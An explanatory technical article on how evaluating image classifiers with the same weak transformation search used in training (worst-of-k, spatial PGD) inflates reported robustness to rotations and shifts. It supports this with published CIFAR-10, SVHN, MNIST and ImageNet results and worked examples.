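# Overstated robustness to parametric transformations when training and testing use the same weak attack

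## What a parametric robustness figure measures

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label. The label should stay the same when a photograph of a dog is turned by ten degrees, but it often changes. Robustness to parametric transformations means keeping the right label under every change of a chosen kind that a few numbers can describe, such as an angle, a shift in pixels or a change of hue. In training, engineers search over those numbers for difficult versions of the training images. In testing, they search for versions that the finished network gets wrong, and the reported robustness is the share of images for which they find none. A weak search can still be useful in training, but in testing it can badly overstate robustness because it misses versions that the network gets wrong.

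### The transformation and its parameter box

Write $T(x;\theta)$ for the image that results from applying a transformation with parameters $\theta$ to an image $x$. The usual example is a rotation combined with a shift. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the image about its centre by an angle $\varphi$ and then move it by $\delta u$ pixels in one direction and $\delta v$ in the other, so that $\theta = (\delta u, \delta v, \varphi)$. A pixel at position $(u,v)$, counted from the centre, moves to

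$$u' = u\cos\varphi - v\sin\varphi + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi + \delta v.$$

The new positions rarely fall on whole pixels, so the software interpolates between neighbours, and it fills the emptied corners with black.

The parameter box, written $\Theta$, is the allowed range of each parameter. For CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, the common choice is rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the image width. Researchers choose these limits, aiming to allow only changes that would not alter a person's answer. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, suggest finding the range of angles over which people take about the same time to name the object.

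Other boxes work the same way. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats hue, saturation, brightness and contrast as parameters alongside rotation. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (Roy, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a box of 32 alignment and modulator tolerances of a simulated optical processor, with no image transformation. Each of these boxes has only a few parameters, while the better-known kind of adversarial attack changes every pixel slightly, which means 3,072 numbers on a CIFAR-10 image. Searching three parameters is nevertheless harder for gradient methods than searching 3,072.

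### Worst-case loss and robust accuracy

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the worst case over the box is

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} L\big(f_w(T(x;\theta)),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label (for the common cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of that probability). Training works on the loss because it varies smoothly. People report accuracy, which counts labels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly at every setting in the box:

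$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f_w(T(x_i;\theta)) = y_i\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image scores 0 if the network mislabels it at any setting in the box. An image that the network labels correctly at 99% of the settings scores the same as one it mislabels at every setting.

A higher loss usually accompanies a wrong label, but not always. Suppose that at one setting the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the nearest rival 0.35, so it classifies the input correctly with a loss of 0.92. At another setting the correct label gets 0.45 and the rival 0.50, so the network misclassifies the input with a loss of only 0.80. A test that keeps only the highest-loss setting would keep the first and miss the misclassification at the second. *Affine-Invariant Robust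 Training* (2020) avoids this by ranking any setting that causes a misclassification above any that does not, and a careful test should do the same.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts the worst-case loss in the place of the ordinary one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, there for small pixel changes. Written for a parameter box, it is

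$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; L\big(f_w(T(x_i;\theta)),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for a bad setting, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, each training step takes a small batch of images, searches the box for each one, replaces the image with the worst version found, and updates the weights as usual. Mądry and colleagues justify the replacement by taking the gradient of the worst-case loss, with respect to the weights, to be the gradient of the plain loss at the worst setting. This justification applies only if the search finds the true worst setting. Otherwise, the update lowers the loss somewhere else in the box and may leave the worst setting as bad as before.

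Adversarial training is slow because the inner search runs for every image at every step. With $K$ steps of gradient ascent per image, it takes roughly $K$ times as much computation as ordinary training (Johnson and Rim, 2026, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*). Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps of 64 images each, or 5.12 million image visits, so trying 775 settings on every visit would take nearly four billion evaluations of the network. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search would slow training by a factor of 100 or 1,000, and ruled it out. Researchers try to speed up even the smaller searches. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) ran its search, over pixel changes rather than parametric transformations, on only a quarter of each batch, which cut a CIFAR-10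 training run from 256 minutes to 199.

### Three ways to search the box

Worst-of-k, the simplest search, draws $k$ settings at random from the box, evaluates the network on each transformed image, and keeps the one with the highest loss. It uses only the network's outputs. Training usually uses $k = 10$, which makes each step about six times slower because it needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each. Raising $k$ moves the method from a single random guess towards an exhaustive search.

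Spatial projected gradient descent (S-PGD), despite its name, takes steps that increase the loss. It starts from a random angle and shift. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these parameters, moves them in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any parameter that has left the allowed range to the edge of that range. The gradient is available because rotation with interpolation is differentiable. The version Yang and colleagues use for training takes five steps.

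Whether a gradient attack finds the worst case in the box depends on the shape of the loss there. The shape is favorable for pixel changes. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient ascent from 100,000 random starting points around single images, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and found many low local peaks, where gradient ascent can get stuck. This can happen even with one parameter. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), a gradient attack on a single camera roll angle stalled at local optima and failed to beat random search.

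Grid search takes a list of values for each parameter and tries every combination. Five values for each of the two shifts and 31 for the angle give 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings per image. Grid accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly at every grid point. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports the same kind of figure for shifts alone on a 13-by-13 grid, once with whole-pixel spacing and once with half-pixel spacing.

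Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations, so a grid suits boxes with only a few parameters. It takes too much compute for training but is practical for a test. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so running the 775-point grid once takes 7.75 million evaluations. The worst-of-10 searches take about 51 million over the training schedule above. A grid misses any transformations between its points, and how fine to make it is a separate question.

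### Why every attack gives an upper bound

A single transformation setting that makes the network mislabel an image is enough to show that the network is not robust on that image, but a search that finds no such setting does not prove robustness, because it may have missed one. Zhao (2026) makes this distinction in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, as does *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Engstrom and colleagues mapped the angles that fooled their networks and found them in scattered patches, so a network that labels an image correctly at 10 and 20 degrees may still fail at 15.

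The inequality behind this is short. Let $A$ be the set of settings that an attack checks on an image, which is some part of the box $\Theta$. The minimum over a part can never be lower than the minimum over the whole:

$$\min_{\theta \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[f_w(T(x;\theta)) = y\big] \;\ge\; \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbf{1}\big[f_w(T(x;\theta)) = y\big].$$

Averaged over the test set, the accuracy measured under any attack is at least the true robust accuracy. This holds for a grid as much as for ten random draws. More settings can only bring the figure down or leave it where it is. (For Roy and colleagues, who measure error where others measure accuracy, the inequality turns round, and a search bounds the worst error from below.)

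How loose the bound can be shows in the figures that Engstrom and colleagues give for one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and no defence at all:

| Test | Settings per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed image | none | 92.62% |
| One random transformation | 1 | 60.93% |
| Gradient ascent on the parameters | 200 steps | 62.69% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 20.13% |
| Grid search | 775 | 2.80% |

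The network's true robust accuracy is at most 2.80%, but an evaluation with only the gradient attack would have given 62.69%. That attack used 200 steps and did no better than a single random transformation. A robustness figure therefore depends on both the network and the attack, and is incomplete without the name of the attack.

A lower bound on robust accuracy comes from certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no setting in the allowed set changes the label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, prefer proofs where they are available, but the methods they survey mostly need a network designed for the purpose. Certificates also tend to understate robustness, because a proof can fail even when the network is robust. Most published figures for rotations, shifts and colours therefore come from attacks and are upper bounds.

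### The same search in training and in testing

In training, a search only has to find an example hard enough that learning from it improves the network, not the hardest one. Under the schedule above, each of the 50,000 training images also comes up about a hundred times, with fresh random draws each time, so worst-of-10 tries around a thousand settings per image, though against a network that keeps changing. Searches that use little compute do well under these conditions. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues got a grid accuracy of 58.90% by training on random rotations and shifts, and 69.17% by training on the worst of ten.

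In testing, the search has to find the worst example, or at least one that makes the network fail if any exists. It searches each image once, and a miss counts as a correct answer in the reported score. The budget also differs from training, because the test runs only once, on a finished network. Yang and colleagues call the training search the defence and the testing search, which is usually more extensive, the attack. Ye and colleagues train with ten gradient steps and test with longer attacks. Matched evaluation means testing a model with the same attack that was used to train it, at the same or a similar budget.

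Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with S-PGD over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, then tested them with both S-PGD and the 775-point grid. Under S-PGD the networks scored 89.87%, just two points below their 91.83% on untransformed images, so a reader would conclude that rotations and shifts hardly affect them. Under the grid they scored 69.74%. That was far better than the 9.52% grid accuracy of ordinary training, but some 2,000 of the 10,000 test images passed the S-PGD test and failed at some setting in the grid. Because grid accuracy is itself an upper bound on robust accuracy, the S-PGD figure overstated these networks' robustness by at least 20 points.

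## Why using one attack for both training and testing inflates the figure

Any weak attack misses some failures. Training against that attack makes the problem worse, because it first removes the failures that the attack finds most easily. The failures that remain are mostly ones the attack tends to miss, so testing with the same attack counts the affected inputs as correct. With a random search, the remaining failures occupy parts of the parameter box too small for a few draws to hit. With a gradient search, they lie where the search stops before reaching them.

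### The failure fraction

Take one image and one finished network, and draw a setting at random from the parameter box. The failure fraction $p$ is the probability that the network mislabels the transformed image:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{\theta \sim \Theta}\big[f_w(T(x;\theta)) \neq y\big].$$

A failure fraction of only 0.01 can still cover a sizable range of transformations. In the CIFAR-10 box of 60 degrees by 6 pixels by 6 pixels, a block 13 degrees wide and 1.3 pixels wide in each shift fills 1% of the volume. With more parameters, a block can cover most of each range and still fill a tiny fraction of the box. In a box with 32 parameters, a block that covers 80% of every range fills less than 0.1% of the volume.

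Engstrom and colleagues measured something close to $p$ by counting, for each image, the share of the 775 grid points at which the network failed. For most images it failed at only a few points, but for a sizeable minority it failed at 20% or more.

Each of the $k$ independent draws in worst-of-k comes out correct with probability $1-p$, so the image passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The expected accuracy under the attack is the average of this over the test images:

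$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big].$$

The true robust accuracy is $P(p=0)$, the share of images with no failing setting at all. (An image could in principle fail at one isolated setting and still have $p=0$. In practice, the network's outputs vary continuously with the angle and the shift, so a wrong label at one setting comes with wrong labels in a small region around it.) The inflation is what remains after subtracting the truth:

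$$A_k - P(p=0) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\,\mathbf{1}[p>0]\big].$$

All of the inflation comes from images that the model misclassifies under at least one transformation. The formula assumes that any misclassified sample of the transformation counts as a failure, even if another sample has a higher loss.

For worst-of-10, the numbers run as follows:

| Failure fraction $p$ | $kp$ | Chance that ten draws hit a failure | Chance that the image passes |
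|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 89.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

### Why training leaves small failure regions behind

The third column also describes training. Each time an image comes up, the worst-of-k search finds a misclassification with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is at most $kp$ and close to $kp$ when $kp$ is small. The average of this probability over the training images is $1-A_k$. Worst-of-k training therefore reduces $1-A_k$, using the loss as a proxy for the error count, and a worst-of-k test then measures $A_k$ on new images. The test score is in effect the training objective, so it has the same gap.

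Consider an image with $p=0.2$ that comes up 100 times during training. The search finds a failure about 89 times. If the updates shrink the failure fraction to 0.01, the search finds one only about 10 times in 100, which cuts the image's contribution to the training error by 89%. The image still contributes zero to true robust accuracy because some transformations still cause failures. Removing these remaining failures would make the image robust, but would lower its training error by only about 0.1, while much larger reductions may still be possible on other images.

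This shows that training does less to correct a failure region as the region shrinks, but it does not prove that the region survives. Cross-entropy rises near a failure before the predicted label changes, so draws that land close by also help, and an update that corrects one image can correct others. Training on the worst of ten draws does remove many failures.

Engstrom and colleagues' published figures suggest, however, that training on the worst of ten transformations shrinks failure regions more than it reduces the number of images that have them. With a single draw, $A_1 = 1-\mathbb{E}[p]$, so accuracy on one random transformation gives the average failure fraction. That fraction was 0.39 for the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and 0.077 for the network trained on the worst of ten, which scored 92.35% on random transformations. This is a fivefold drop, whereas the share of images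 that failed somewhere on the grid fell only about threefold, from 97% to 31%.

Those 31% include the images that the second network got wrong even without a transformation, about 9% of the test set. If these fail over 80% of the box, they account for 0.069 of the 0.077, and the remaining images, 22% of the test set, have an average failure fraction of roughly 0.03. Ten draws would miss a failure of that size about three times in four. The 80% is a guess, but any high value leads to a similar conclusion.

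Raising $k$ in training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With twenty draws instead of ten, a region half the size produces the same training error. Yang and colleagues tried this with two versions of their method, both of which penalize changes in the network's output under a transformation. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.34% to 77.52% for one and from 75.90% to 76.78% for the other, but training took about three times as long.

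Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, give a starker example that uses rendered scenes instead of photographs. A program turns a list of numbers into a scene and its correct answer. In one task, 13 numbers fix the room, the camera and the furniture, and the network marks the pixels that belong to a chair. They trained networks on 5.12 million randomly drawn scenes and tested them on 65,536 more, drawn the same way. The largest error on any test scene, measured as average cross-entropy per pixel, was 0.004. A search over the same 13 numbers found scenes with an error of 4.77, about 1,200 times as large.

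Their measurements on another task, estimating the orientation of surfaces, show that random training covers the difficult parts of a box thinly. They divided six of the parameters into 262,144 cells. Random training gave a typical cell 19 scenes, while training guided by a search gave the most heavily sampled 1% of cells 40 times as many scenes as random training did. Roy and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulated optical processor, where they trained 100 networks on random hardware settings. For 97 of the networks, none of 1,000 random test settings doubled the normal error, but a search found a setting that did for 72 of the 100.

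### Two worked examples

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, of which 500 are robust everywhere in the box and 500 have a failure fraction of 0.2. Worst-of-10 gives an expected accuracy of

$$A_{10} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^{10} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.107 = 55.4\%.$$

The truth is 50%, so the test is off by about five points. Now train the network further, so that the 500 failing images go from $p=0.2$ to $p=0.01$ and nothing else changes:

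$$A_{10} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.904 = 95.2\%.$$

The measured robust accuracy has risen by about 40 points, but the true robust accuracy is still 50%, because the model still misclassifies the same 500 images under at least one transformation. The extra training did raise accuracy on a single random transformation from 90% to 99.5%, and that may be the figure that matters for an application in which angles and shifts arrive at random. That figure is average accuracy, whereas the test was meant to measure the worst case.

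The second example has a mixture of failure sizes. Of 1,000 images, 700 have $p=0$, 200 have $p=0.01$ and 100 have $p=0.2$. Then

$$A_{10} = 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.904 + 0.1 \times 0.107 = 0.7 + 0.181 + 0.011 = 89.2\%,$$

while the truth is 70%. Of the 19 points of inflation, 18 come from the images with small failure regions and only one from the images that fail over a fifth of the box. This test set returns later, when larger budgets bring the measured figure down.

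The same attack can inflate one network's score more than another's, and so rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose 30% of images can fail for network A, each with a chance of $p=0.01$ per random transformation, and 25% can fail for network B, each with $p=0.5$. Worst-of-10 scores A at 97.1% and B at 75.0%, which puts A 22 points ahead. The true figures are 70% and 75%, so B is the more robust network. Worst-of-10 training tends to produce networks like A, and a leaderboard that ranks by worst-of-10 will favour them.

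### When a gradient search stalls

S-PGD starts at a random setting and climbs the loss, so the outcome depends on the share $q$ of starting points from which the climb reaches a failure, not only on the size of the failure region. An image passes $r$ independent restarts with probability $(1-q)^r$. If the climb works well, $q$ is far larger than $p$, because starts well outside the failure region still lead into it. If the climb stalls, $q$ is no larger than $p$. It can even be zero while $p$ is positive if the attack checks only the setting where it stops, and then no number of restarts will find the failure.

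A gradient attack can stall because of the shape of the loss surface, however the network was trained. The gradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues did no better than one random draw on a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained on such attacks, so on average $q$ was no larger than $p$. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found fewer low peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. Their clearest case is a network for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, trained with random rotations and shifts. It scored 65.96% on untransformed images and 66.05% under the gradient attack, but its grid accuracy was 32.90%.

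Short steps also inflate the figure. For training, Yang and colleagues take five steps of size 0.03 for each shift and 0.3 for the angle, which match 1% of 3 pixels and of 30 degrees. If these sizes are in pixels and degrees, and each step has a fixed length, a run ends within 0.15 pixels and 1.5 degrees of where it began. The attack is then close to a single random draw, slightly refined, and the 89.87% that their networks scored under S-PGD is about what one would expect from it. Step length cannot explain Engstrom and colleagues' result, because their 200 steps were long enough to cross the allowed range of shifts and angles.

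Training can also make the stalling worse, because the network's weights determine both the loss at every setting and where a climb on that loss ends. Each update lowers the loss at the setting the search returns. It can do this by lowering the highest loss in the box, as intended, or by reshaping the loss surface so that the climb ends at a setting with low loss while the true maximum stays as high as before. In both cases the training loss falls and the network appears robust when the same search is used at test time.

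The published figures do not show how much of the 20-point gap in Yang and colleagues' S-PGD-trained networks comes from each of these causes. Nugent and Deng's results hint that fitting to the search matters in a parameter box. They trained some networks against an evolutionary search, which samples a group of settings and moves the next group towards the worst ones. They then tested every network with a much stronger version of that search and a second kind of search, using two million queries per network. On their hardest task, which has 69 parameters, they also tested each network on the difficult scenes that these searches had found for the other networks. This raised the worst error by a factor of 2.65 for the networks trained against the search, and by at most 1.58 for the rest. They attribute the searches' failure to find these larger errors to the number of parameters. But all the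 networks faced the same 69 parameters, so the difference may partly reflect what each had trained against.

A gradient search does not always stall in a parameter box. In Roy and colleagues' 32-parameter box, 30 gradient steps from near the centre were the strongest single method on three of four tasks against networks trained on settings from the box.

### Precedents in pixel-space training

Researchers first saw networks overfit to their training attack in work on small pixel changes, where each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$. The attack that needs the least computation in that setting is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so it finds the worst case only if the loss is close to linear over that distance.

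Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples, then tested it on clean images and on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 8$ on the usual 0-to-255 scale. It scored 76.6% on the clean images and 88.7% on the attacked ones, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to infer the label from it. In their experiments, the effect vanished with attacks that do not use the true label, and with attacks of many steps.

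The figure from matched training and testing was still inflated when the attack avoided the true label. They trained another network with a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the network rates least likely. It scored 74.5% against that attack, up from 27.2% for ordinary training, but only 3.0% against the same attack run in ten small steps, up from 1.8%. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never used the true label. It attributes this to the gradient, because near some clean images a step in the direction meant to raise the loss lowers it instead.

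Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave the general account. One-step training, they pointed out, has two very different kinds of perfect solution. With $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ for the attacked image and $x'$ for any image within $\varepsilon$ of the original, one is a robust network,

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \approx \max_{x'} L(x') \approx 0,$$

and the other is a network on which the attack fails,

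$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{x'} L(x').$$

They called the second a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, in which a learning system meets its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. They then looked for it in a network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On an ordinary network, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but on this one it achieved only 7%. The gradients were larger than before, but they pointed in unhelpful directions. One-step examples computed on the network itself fooled it 26.6% of the time, while those computed on an unrelated network fooled it 36.3% of the time, so a one-step attacker with full access to the network would have done better using the unrelated one.

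*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) uses the name catastrophic overfitting for this collapse, which can be sudden, with accuracy under a multi-step attack dropping to zero within a short stretch of training. The paper's FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% against an attack with 50 gradient steps and ten restarts. Starting FGSM from a random point, with a slightly larger step, raised accuracy under that attack to 46.06%. This was not far below the 50.69% from training with seven steps, which took more than five times as long.

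*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded both accuracies through such a collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone testing only with FGSM would have seen accuracy roughly double as the robustness disappeared. Before that point, the average losses under the two attacks were never more than 5% apart, so an early comparison of the weak attack with a strong one would have found nothing wrong.

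They also showed that the random start helps because it shortens the average change to the image, which keeps the attack within the distance over which the loss is nearly linear. A shorter FGSM step with no randomness worked about as well, with 45.35% accuracy against 45.60%. The random start raised the largest usable $\varepsilon$ from 6 to 9, but at 10 accuracy was again zero. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients at nearby points differ.

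Later work found that a random start can also fail when training runs longer. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training with a random start still collapsed after about 15,000 batches. FGSM without a random start stayed robust if a few batches of multi-step training followed each collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass over the training data to the 70th.

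These cases all involve one-step attacks that perturb thousands of pixels. They show that training can defeat an attack without making the network robust, but not that S-PGD training does so when the attack searches a bounded range of three parameters and already gets stuck on the loss surface.

### Why a fresh random seed does not help

Zhao lists three reasons why a network can seem robust: the attack is too weak, its optimisation is poorly conditioned, or the network masks its gradients. Worst-of-k uses no gradients, so only the first applies to it. All three can affect S-PGD, and the remedy depends on which one is at work:

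| Attack | How it misses a failure | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-k | Every draw lands outside the failure region | Finds a region of size $p$ after about $1/p$ draws on average |
| S-PGD with few short steps | The run ends near its random start, outside the region | More restarts act much like more random draws |
| S-PGD with many steps | The climb stops on a low peak or a flat area | More steps do little; restarts help only if some starts lead to a failure |

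Testing with a new random seed does not solve the problem of matched evaluation, even though the network has never seen those particular settings. A new seed would help if the network had memorised particular settings, but worst-of-k training draws new ones each time it visits an example, so there is no fixed list to memorise. The network has instead adapted to the distribution of the draws, and a new seed draws from the same distribution.

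In the second worked example, a new seed changes which of the 300 failing images pass, and the total moves by about half a point (one standard deviation). Ten seeds would give figures mostly between 88% and 90%, averaging about 89.2%, but the true figure is 70%. The close agreement shows only that the sampling noise is small, though it makes the figure look reliable. Counting an image as a failure if any of the ten runs breaks it is a different test, because it pools the draws into worst-of-100.

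For S-PGD, a new seed changes only the starting points. If training already used random starts, the network has adapted to attacks that start throughout the allowed parameter range, and new starts lead to the same low maxima of the loss. A random start does reveal the weakness of a network trained without one. Tramèr and colleagues broke their one-step-trained networks by adding a small random step before the gradient step, because the misleading gradients were close to the clean image. This worked because the test attack differed from the training attack, and changing the seed alone does not create that difference.

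## How large the inflation was when a stronger search checked

The inflation is a network's accuracy under a weak attack minus its accuracy under a stronger one. Yang and colleagues measured both for networks trained against S-PGD, and published nine pairs of results covering three datasets and three training methods. One of these is the CIFAR-10 pair quoted earlier, 89.87% under S-PGD and 69.74% on the grid.

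### Spatial PGD against a 775-point grid

Besides CIFAR-10, the experiments used SVHN, which contains house-number digits cropped from street photographs, and CIFAR-100, which has similar images to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The parameter box was the same for all three. The network was a ResNet-32, a common, modest-sized image classifier, and each figure is an average over five training runs.

In all nine cases, S-PGD selected the transformed version of each training image. The network then trained on either the transformed images alone or both the transformed and original images. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) also uses both, and it penalizes the squared distance between the network's raw outputs for each original image and its transformed version. This pushes the network to give the same answer to both.

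| Dataset | Network learns from | Untransformed | S-PGD | Grid | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Transformed images | 96.06% | 95.46% | 87.29% | 8.2 points |
| SVHN | Both | 96.27% | 95.26% | 84.81% | 10.5 points |
| SVHN | Both, with ALP | 96.30% | 95.92% | 92.42% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformed images | 91.83% | 89.87% | 69.74% | 20.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 92.19% | 88.84% | 64.26% | 24.6 points |
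| CIFAR-10 | Both, with ALP | 89.70% | 88.15% | 77.72% | 10.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformed images | 68.87% | 65.56% | 37.87% | 27.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 71.11% | 65.01% | 33.40% | 31.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Both, with ALP | 68.44% | 66.04% | 52.58% | 13.5 points |

On CIFAR-100, two of the networks are robust on about two thirds of the images when tested with S-PGD, but on little more than one third when tested with the grid. The SVHN gaps are small in percentage points but large relative to the networks' low error rates. The SVHN network trained on both kinds of image has an error rate of 4.7% under S-PGD and 15.2% under the grid, more than three times as high. All of these gaps are also slightly too small, because a finer grid lowered the accuracy of other networks in the same paper by up to 2.5 more points.

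S-PGD also removed much less accuracy than the grid search. On the CIFAR-10 network trained on transformed images, the grid search lowered accuracy by 22 points from its level on untransformed images, while S-PGD lowered it by 2 points, or 9% as much. Across the nine networks, the drop from S-PGD was 7% to 16% of the drop from the grid search.

The comparison has two limits. Yang and colleagues report the length of the S-PGD search for training but not for testing, so a longer search might have made the test attack more effective. They also tested S-PGD only on networks trained with it, so it is unclear how much of its poor performance came from that training and how much from a weakness it would have against any network.

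### When the ranking changes

Ranking the three CIFAR-10 networks by S-PGD accuracy puts the one trained on transformed images first, at 89.87%, and the ALP network last, at 88.15%. On the grid, the ALP network comes first by 8 points. Chance variation between training runs does not explain the reversal, since the standard errors of these six figures are at most 0.35 points.

S-PGD changed so few answers that its scores mostly reflect each network's accuracy on untransformed images. The ALP network is about two points less accurate than the others on those images. It lost the least under S-PGD, 1.55 points, but still scored below them. The grid search lowers accuracy by 12 to 28 points, so how well each network handles transformations determines the ranking.

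On SVHN and CIFAR-100, the networks rank in the same order under S-PGD and the grid, but the differences between them nearly disappear under S-PGD. On CIFAR-100, the ALP network leads by half a point under S-PGD, about the size of its standard error, and by almost 15 points on the grid. A researcher with only the S-PGD figures could reasonably have concluded that the penalty did nothing and dropped it.

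Yang and colleagues chose the penalty weight by grid accuracy on the test images, which favours ALP in the grid column. This probably matters little beside gaps of 5 to 15 points. When they trained with random transformations or worst-of-k, the networks with a penalty did better than those without one over a wide range of weights.

### Ten random draws, 200 gradient steps and a grid

Engstrom and colleagues had earlier compared three attacks on 13 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: worst-of-10, a gradient attack of 200 steps (each 1% of the parameter range), and the 775-point grid. They used the usual box, with shifts of up to 24 pixels on the larger ImageNet images. None of the networks had trained against a gradient search over this box, so the experiment shows how weak the gradient attack is without matched training.

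The gradient attack was weak on all 13 networks, lowering accuracy less in 200 steps than ten random draws did. One CIFAR-10 network, trained with random augmentation (a fresh random rotation and shift each time an image was used), scored 85.92% under the gradient attack and 58.9% on the grid. This 27-point gap is larger than any of the three that Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 after S-PGD training, so a gap that large does not require matched training.

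The table below compares ordinary networks and those trained with random augmentation. The percentage in brackets is the share of the grid search's accuracy drop that the attack using less compute also produced.

| Network | Untransformed | Worst-of-10 | Gradient attack | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 73.32% (35%) | 79.84% (27%) | 26.02% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53% | 98.33% (32%) | 98.78% (20%) | 95.79% |
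| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 20.13% (81%) | 62.69% (33%) | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02% | 79.92% (32%) | 85.92% (13%) | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 47.83% (63%) | 63.12% (29%) | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96% | 50.62% (46%) | 66.05% (0%) | 32.90% |

In all six comparisons, worst-of-10 produced a smaller share of the grid's accuracy drop on the augmented network than on the ordinary one, as the failure-fraction argument predicts. On CIFAR-10, the share was 81% for the ordinary network and 32% for the augmented one. Augmentation made the networks more robust (CIFAR-10 grid accuracy rose from 3% to 59%), but it also made worst-of-10 a poorer test of their robustness.

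Worst-of-10 also overstated the grid accuracy of the ordinary MNIST network, which had no special training and the easy task of reading handwritten digits. The gap was 47 points, against 17 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The MNIST network classified 94.23% of digits correctly under a single random transformation, so its average failure fraction was below 6%, although 74% of the digits failed somewhere on the grid. Only about 10% of the digits that were correct before any transformation failed at a fifth or more of the grid points. Most of the vulnerable digits therefore had small failure regions, which ten draws usually miss. On CIFAR-10, the average failure fraction was 0.39, so ten draws were much more likely to find a failure.

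These attacks also ranked networks in the wrong order. Engstrom and colleagues included networks trained against small pixel changes, training that gives little protection against rotation. On MNIST, such a network scored slightly higher than the ordinary one under the gradient attack, 81.23% against 79.84%, but far lower under the grid search, 1.20% against 26.02%. The gradient attack overstated the pixel-trained network's accuracy by 80 points, the largest inflation in the comparison. Worst-of-10 ranked the MNIST pair correctly but made a smaller error on CIFAR-10. It put the pixel-trained network just below the ordinary one, at 19.38% against 20.13%, while the grid search put it above, at 6.02% against 2.80%.

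### What a matched random test would have shown

The comparison of attacks leaves out the networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten. For those, they published only the accuracy on one random transformation and the accuracy on the grid:

| Network | One random transformation | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training | 92.35% | 69.17% |
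| ImageNet, random augmentation | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 training | 73.19% | 52.76% |

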